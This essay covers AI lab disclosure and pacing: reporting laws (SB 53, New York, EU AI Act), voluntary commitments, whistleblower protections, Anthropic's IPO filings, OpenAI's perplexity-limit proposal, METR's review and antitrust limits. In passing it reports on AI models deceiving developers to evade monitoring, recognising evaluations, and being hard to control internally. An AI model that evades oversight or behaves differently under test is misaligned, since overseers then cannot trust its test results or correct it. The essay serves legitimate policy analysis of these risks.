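*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs report incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, independent experts and one another. Commercially sensitive details, such as how labs train their models, would go only to governments. Labs would receive reports only if they also contributed them. This would stop a lab from using others' reports without sharing its own, but it would also exclude uncooperative labs, which may be the most likely to have an accident.

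Computer security has faced similar problems. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that norms for reporting flaws improved both practice and public trust in that field, and that AI is repeating its early difficulties. Unclear rules still make it risky for researchers to disclose flaws, so the paper argues for settling those rules quickly.

Sharing a safety technique can backfire if rivals use it to release stronger models sooner. Training on human feedback, which made chatbots worth selling, shows that this can happen. In the example with five labs, the whole benefit disappears if the other four respond by taking enough new risks to return to 4%. The danger is smaller with a report like the one Irregular's customers needed in April, because it would have led them to check an internet connection without giving them anything to sell.

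## Laws and agreements that make labs disclose

A lab that discloses more than its rivals gives them information and gets none in return. Under a rule that binds every lab, its rivals have to disclose too. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical lab, and two competitors are equally advanced. A lab that publishes its test results loses 6 points, 3 to each of the other two. Each publication also makes accidents in the industry less likely, which benefits every lab by 2 points. If Northgate publishes alone, it ends up 4 points worse off. If all three publish, each loses 6 points, gains 3 from each rival and gains 6 from the safer industry, so each ends up 6 points better off.

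The rule still needs a penalty. If the other two labs publish and Northgate doesn't, Northgate gains 10, which is 4 more than it would gain by obeying. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine has to be above 8 to deter it.

A rule that treats every lab alike can also hurt some labs more than others. If Northgate is ahead, its results might be worth 6 to each rival, while each rival's results are worth only 1 to Northgate. Northgate then ends up 4 worse off even if every lab complies, so it has reason to lobby against the rule or for a generous trade secret exemption. A competitor outside the law's reach benefits most, because it can read the other labs' disclosures without publishing its own results.

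### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text closely follows California's, takes effect a year later. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

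The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how the makers of the most powerful models can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

| | California | New York | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report on each new model by the day of its release | Much the same | Summary of the training data; summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
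| What the authorities see | Summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Similar | Full framework and model reports; technical documentation on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a lab may leave out in public | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
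| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws roughly separate what a model can do from how it was built. The public learns what the model can do and how the lab tested it, while details of its architecture and training go to European regulators, who must keep them confidential. California lets a lab redact trade secrets, but the lab must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

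The American fines are tiny for the biggest labs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), or about $1 million every eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be about $1 billion if calculated on its revenue for the first nine months of the year. In California, a lab probably has more to fear from the publicity around a lawsuit than from the fine.

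SB 53 also requires a lab to follow the framework it publishes. This turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty, but it gives the lab a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework for the law. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it contains nothing binding on internal deployments. Amodei cites Anthropic's support for SB 53 as one sign that the company takes safety seriously. Both can be right, since a lab may accept a burdensome law and still write the least demanding framework the law allows.

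Incident reporting has a bigger gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so a lab could argue that most of them fell outside the definition. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, which might have been legal under California law because the 15-day reporting deadline might not have applied.

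Labs that face several overlapping laws also have a reason to want a single federal one. Mowshowitz found a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic stronger than an earlier proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. A uniform federal rule would remove the disadvantage of complying alone, even if the rule were weak.

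### Models that stay inside

California's law is the clearest of these on internal models. It requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York takes a similar approach.

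But a lab owes the public report only when it deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available for others to use. Access mainly for testing doesn't count, but a restricted release to customers probably does. A lab that gave Heron to six drug companies would therefore probably owe a public report, while a lab that used Heron only in its own laboratories would not. The state keeps the internal summaries confidential, and labs needn't describe a model's capabilities in them except where those bear on catastrophic risk.

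The EU AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market. It exempts research before then, and one of its recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. However, a lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The EU's code of practice also asks signatories to assess risks throughout development. The Commission may therefore learn of a model during training if the lab plans to sell it in Europe. A model meant only to speed up the lab's own research is the most likely to be exempt.

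Confidential reports let officials learn about a lab's new capabilities sooner, but they don't do the same for competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, pacing depends on rivals seeing each other's progress, so a summary filed confidentially with California wouldn't help unless someone shared enough of it to reassure those rivals.

### Promises to governments

Before these laws, governments relied on promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and report on significant new models. The commitments covered only models stronger than the best available at the time, and they set no deadline for the reports and no penalty for skipping them.

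Other companies joined the White House commitments later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A low score can mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well but keeps the details secret from thieves, so the study is better evidence about disclosure than about security.

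At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They promised transparency too, except about commercially sensitive information whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Most of the leading American labs published a framework in time, but xAI had only a draft and several companies had nothing. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was keeping them.

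Labs' promises changed what they publish. Safety frameworks were rare before the Seoul summit and became normal afterwards, and SB 53 then made them compulsory for large developers. Labs have been less reliable in keeping promises that had a deadline or depended on their own judgement of which models are significant.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling it "morally binding". Altman says the labs also agreed to set standards and best practices for safety.

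An outside auditor could make this accord stronger than the 2023 promises, which left each company to report on itself, but only if the auditor can see internal models and publish its findings. The accord leaves out Chinese labs, so it can only partly reassure anyone worried about losing a race.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell the authorities what a company leaves out, if they won't be fired for it. SB 53 forbids labs to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

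The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and finds something alarming has to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for workers who report crimes and other illegal acts. Neither law is much help to someone who talks to a journalist, so the two dozen sources who told Axios in November about hard-to-control internal models were probably wise to stay anonymous.

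European protection is wider. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and, in some emergencies, people who go straight to the public.

Contracts can silence staff as effectively as the threat of dismissal. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said no employee had lost anything under the clause, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

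### What a listed company owes its investors

Anthropic's listing gave its staff another way to report concerns, because American law protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. It also added investors to the people who read the company's disclosures. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed publicly in October, and its shares started trading on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until next year, so it doesn't have to publish such filings yet.

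A prospectus must include the company's accounts, important contracts, ownership and main risks. If it contains a material falsehood or omits something material that the rules require, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. This liability explains much of the length of Anthropic's risk section. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company even warns about accidents at other labs, because a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation.

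Rivals could learn a good deal about Anthropic's computing power from the filing. Mowshowitz cites The Wall Street Journal's breakdown of Anthropic's cloud contracts, which commit it to paying Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, regardless of how much it uses. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* put the firm commitments at $417 billion or more, which cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double. In the amended filing of 2 November, the total had reached about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Labs normally guard such figures because computing power is a good guide to how large a model they can train. Securities law made Anthropic publish them because investors need to know what the company owes.

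Investors learned less about safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that a draft of the prospectus didn't state how much the company spends on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. The draft was more open about testing, warning that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which significantly limits what the company can conclude from the results, and that some capabilities may be discovered only after a release has led to a serious incident.

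Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish quarterly and annual accounts and report certain important events within days. It must report a cybersecurity incident, for example, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. But it has no general duty to tell investors everything they would like to know. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence isn't fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can be. Anthropic could therefore go some time without disclosing a new internal model, as long as nothing it said became misleading.

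The test is whether a reasonable investor would care, so the same event can be reportable at one company and not at another. A pause in training would matter a lot to shareholders of Anthropic, which earns substantially all its revenue from AI, but it might matter little to shareholders of Google's parent company, which has a huge advertising business. Shareholders who want more information about safety can't outvote Anthropic's management, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote.

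### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

In November OpenAI published internal log-perplexity figures in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, though no law required it to. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. It fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for GPT-4, then to 2.1 (a log-perplexity of 0.76) for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

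OpenAI measured this on its own code because it relies on that test most to track pretraining. Pachocki attributes the faster progress of 2026 mainly to long-running research and investment in computing, and only a little to automation. But he thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it just did in mathematics, and he doubts that research on monitoring would keep up.

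He proposes that labs agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models and try to find holes in their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them, including inside the lab. He also proposes the common limit on development, which would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs could cross this limit once they reached a milestone, and his example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

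Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the pace Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, about 0.156 a year, a lab would reach that range five or six months after reaching 0.76. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would take about three years. If the recent trend is real and lasts, the labs have months to agree on a limit above that range.

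The post concedes four weaknesses:

- **Labs' scores aren't directly comparable.** They train on different data and use different test texts.
- **Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task.** Nobody needs a model to guess the next token of OpenAI's code, so the score matters only because other abilities tend to improve with it.
- **It misses progress after pretraining.** Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
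- **Nobody knows the lowest possible score.** Some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, but a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%.

The third weakness is the most serious for a limit. Mowshowitz observed that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a cap just below GPT-4's score would hardly have restrained the company during the nearly three years in which it invented reasoning models. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to capture that progress, but he doesn't name them.

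Comparing labs' models is an easier problem. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, but one reads it in tokens that average four characters and the other in tokens that average three. If the first scores 0.80 per token, the second scores 0.60, because it spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides the total uncertainty in bits by the length of the text in bytes. Both models would then score about 0.29. Labs would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

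Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Mowshowitz believes Pachocki's account of the sudden mathematical results but isn't convinced that lower perplexity caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving. He also quotes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That makes it hard to set a limit just short of a dangerous ability.

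Reuters observed that the plan also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki didn't propose a number for the first limit or a date.

Only Microsoft is known to have reciprocated. Its MAI-2 Base model scored close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores are directly comparable because both models use the same tokenizer. Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text was a special case. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI and had less reason than most to worry about helping it. As of 23 November, Hindustan Times had found no such figures from any other lab. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs even if outsiders can't compare them with OpenAI's,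 because the trend within one company's models would be informative enough.

### Calls to pace the frontier

Others in the industry had been asking for a collective slowdown for months. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Later in the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

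Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, which is unusual for a petition by employees. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals has reason to ask for a rule that binds them too. A company could also safely ask for such a rule without wanting to slow down, as long as it thinks governments won't adopt one, and meanwhile cite the letter as proof that it has no choice. A lab's voluntary actions are better evidence of its motives.

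In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, which the news agency ANI listed as embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also listed Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI unit as supporters, and Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as opponents.

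Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Amodei was calling for labs to slow down together, so the release didn't break a promise. It was also consistent with the company's statement to investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose out to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. A company that believes this will expect to lose out if it slows down alone, and a pacing agreement would have to cover the automation of research to have much effect.

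### What evaluators see, who pays and what they may publish

Embedded evaluators suit a pacing agreement because they can check a lab's internal progress without revealing its methods to rivals. METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn is the best available example of what they might do. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review began "well before and is separate from" the promised embedded evaluators, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

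METR spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't have unlimited access, but that it says Anthropic shared much more than it had expected. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

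The report of 5 November estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them around twelve times as productive. That figure deserves much less weight than the test scores because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

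The review also disclosed models that outsiders hadn't known about. It called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reported that their training had finished between July and October. Neither competitive pressure nor any public report required by law had revealed them. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. A government that followed only public releases would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

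Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached it, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it now has. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make research about 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. But METR's range of estimates extends well above that, and the company may have changed between August and October. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

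Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from labs, though they give it access and free use of their models. It also uses the models for its own research and engineering. This creates less of a conflict of interest than financial auditing, where the company being audited pays the auditor. But METR still depends on the labs for access, and a lab that disliked a report could decline to invite it back. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

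Anthropic could also redact the report. It removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, and the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing. That warning is valuable because it lets readers know they are relying on METR's judgement. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was hiding research methods, which would be a fair reason to redact, or facts that would have worried investors two weeks before the shares began trading. Calvin suspects that the full version contains Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information.

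A better arrangement would settle in advance what a lab may redact. For example, Northgate could redact how it trained Heron, but not how well Heron performs or whether the evaluator thinks it is safe. A second outsider who had seen the full text could then confirm that the cuts don't change the conclusions. Rivals would learn how well Heron performs, as they would from any published score, but not how Northgate trained it.

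### When rivals compare notes

Competition law limits what labs can agree among themselves to disclose. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long been wary of competitors exchanging information that could help them coordinate. Labs take the greatest legal risk when they exchange prices or plans for future products, and much less when they exchange technical information about a danger. In 2014 the federal competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

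OpenAI's perplexity figures pose little antitrust risk because it published them on its own and made them available to everyone. If two labs privately swapped scores for unreleased models, each would learn how soon the other might have a better product, and a court could ask whether they were using that information to compete less. The risk would be lower if an evaluator collected both sets of scores and reported only whether each lab was keeping to a limit.

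The limit itself is the harder problem, because labs that agree to develop better models more slowly are agreeing to compete less. In 1969 the US government sued American car makers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. Those cases involved technology that protected the public, whereas labs would be delaying technology they think is dangerous. That makes the labs more sympathetic but may not make their agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding led to unsafe buildings, ruling that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

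Encouragement from the White House wouldn't necessarily protect them either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't defend price-fixing by arguing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Signatories to an accord that no statute backs are in a similar position if they use it to agree on a common pace of development.

American law protects labs' right to ask the government for a rule, even if they ask together and would benefit commercially. Labs can also slow down individually, publish their own scores and invite evaluators in. Congress could go further by exempting a supervised pacing agreement from competition law or by setting the limit itself. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to act, which was legally the safest option for its signatories.
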